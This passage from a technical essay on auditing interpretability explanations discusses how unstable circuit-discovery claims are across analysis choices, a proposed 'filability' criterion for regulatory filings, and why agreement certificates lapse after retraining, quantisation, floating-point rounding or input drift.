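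Before the main run, Mahale registered a grid of seven kinds of choice: the search objective, the patching method, the source of the patches, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven search objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations of choices. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. In the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a short claim about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

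The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of specifications. The most common statement (41% of the total) was that the behaviour came from a large circuit mainly in early layers. The second most common (28%) was that it came from a small circuit mainly in late layers. The median overlap between two circuits, measured as the connections in both as a share of those in either, was 4%. The evaluation metric was the most influential choice, but even when it was fixed, the statements differed in 59.4% of pairs.

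Circuit size accounts for much of this variation. Mahale compared the discovered circuits with random circuits of the same sizes:

| Pairs compared | Discovered circuits: claims differ | Random circuits: claims differ |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same size, with size left out of the claim | 27.1% | 38.2% |

When size is held fixed, the discovered circuits are more consistent than the random ones, although more than a quarter of pairs still differ. The discovered circuits look less consistent in the first row because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 components of the model, so it always produces the same statement.

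Mahale proposes a criterion called filability for deciding whether such a claim is stable enough to file with a regulator. The analyst lists the defensible specifications, applies a published, deterministic rule that turns each result into a claim, and calculates the share of specifications that give the most common claim. That claim is filable at tolerance α if the share is at least 1 − α. For example, if seven of ten specifications give one claim and three give another, the share is 70%, below the 80% required at α = 0.2. In this example, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of specifications give different claims. The study's share was 41%, well below the 80% required at the loosest tolerance.

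An analyst could pass this test by making the claims vague, since a rule with only one possible claim always scores 100%. The result also depends on which specifications survive. One of the four evaluation metrics almost never failed the threshold rule, so it accounted for 52% of the surviving specifications, about twice its intended weight. The auditor should therefore ask how many specifications the analyst discarded and why.

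The main objection to the study is that different circuits may be functionally equivalent, in which case the conflicting statements describe interchangeable parts of one network. This would fit the earlier findings on non-identifiability. Bayat Makou and colleagues provide evidence for this equivalence. They found 75 circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, but those found on one frequency band generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the performance.

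Mahale replies that the circuits in the new study are not interchangeable, because they had similar accuracy but were often right on different examples. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples on average, which is barely more than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015.

This reply shows that the circuits aren't all equivalent, but it is less convincing about those that perform the task well. Accuracy rose with circuit size from 51%, about chance for a choice between two names, to 95%, and a third of the claims came from circuits with only ten connections. Circuits that fail at the task can't be equivalent versions of a mechanism that performs it, so the low kappa partly reflects poor fidelity. A fairer test would compare only circuits that match the network closely. The largest circuits don't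 settle whether accurate circuits are equivalent, because all those with at least 5,000 connections produced the same statement, and so did random circuits of that size.

The study covers one model and one task, and a planned replication on Pythia-160m has not yet been run. An auditor can still use the idea by repeating a comparison with other defensible choices. On the square from 0 to 0.5, A and B agree whether the analyst compares outputs or predicted classes. On the square from 0 to 0.6, with a tolerance of 0.1, they agree on classes but not on outputs, so the verdict depends on which of the two the analyst compares.

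### When a certificate lapses

Retraining the network can make two explanations unfaithful to it without affecting their agreement with each other. A and B are fixed formulas, so they still agree on the square from 0 to 0.5 after N is retrained. But if retraining turned N into ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 0.4), the network would output 0.4 at (0.5, 0.5), where both surrogates would still output 1. Circuits and attributions depend on the network's weights, so for them retraining also invalidates the certificate of agreement.

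After a small update to the network, the analyst may be able to extend the old certificate. If a surrogate was within 0.05 of the network and the network's output has changed by at most 0.02 on the regime, the surrogate is still within 0.07. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that an update kept the weights within a declared limit, without revealing the weights. An analyst who knows how sensitive the output is to the weights can use this limit to bound the change in output, but the bound can be much larger than the actual change.

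Quantisation, which stores numbers at lower precision, can invalidate even a proof. If it changed the threshold in B from 1 to 0.99, A and B would differ by 0.01 at (0.5, 0.5), which exceeds the tolerance of 0. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) notes that properties of a floating-point network need not hold after quantisation.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that rounding can cause a formally verified program to issue false certificates for image classifiers. The program certifies that no change to an image below a given size can alter the predicted class. For ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about 0.000002 or less. In 16-bit arithmetic, the changes were thousands of times larger.

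Murray then modified a digit classifier by adding large numbers that almost cancel in exact arithmetic but cause rounding errors on a computer. Its accuracy barely changed, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the standard size of change, but at least 24 of these certificates were false. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of arithmetic operations and used them to mislead every verifier they tested. Moving a network to different hardware or software is therefore another reason to recheck its certificate, especially if the network's supplier has an incentive to cheat.

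If the distribution of inputs changes, a proof for a region remains true, though it may cover fewer of the inputs that people use. A sampling result no longer applies, because it concerns only the distribution that was sampled.

If the regime is a region, a program can check whether each input lies inside it before anyone relies on the certificate. For the certificate for A and B, the program only needs to check each feature's range. More complicated regimes need other checks. If the regime were all nonnegative inputs with s at most 1, the input (0.9, 0.8) would pass a range check from 0 to 1 on each feature but lie outside the regime. If the regime depends on the network's confidence, the program has to run the network first. When an input is outside the regime, the program can withhold the explanation, or run both explanations and flag a difference above the tolerance.

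The analyst needs a sample of recent inputs to tell whether the distribution has changed. They can train a classifier to distinguish recent inputs from the certified sample. If it does clearly better than chance on held-out examples, the distribution has changed, but if it doesn't, the distribution may still have changed. A more direct method is to test the explanations again on a random sample of recent inputs. If they agree on all 299 inputs in a sample, the analyst can renew a 1% bound on the disagreement rate for that period at 95% confidence. To keep the total error probability for 12 monthly tests at 5%, each test needs 546 inputs with no disagreements.
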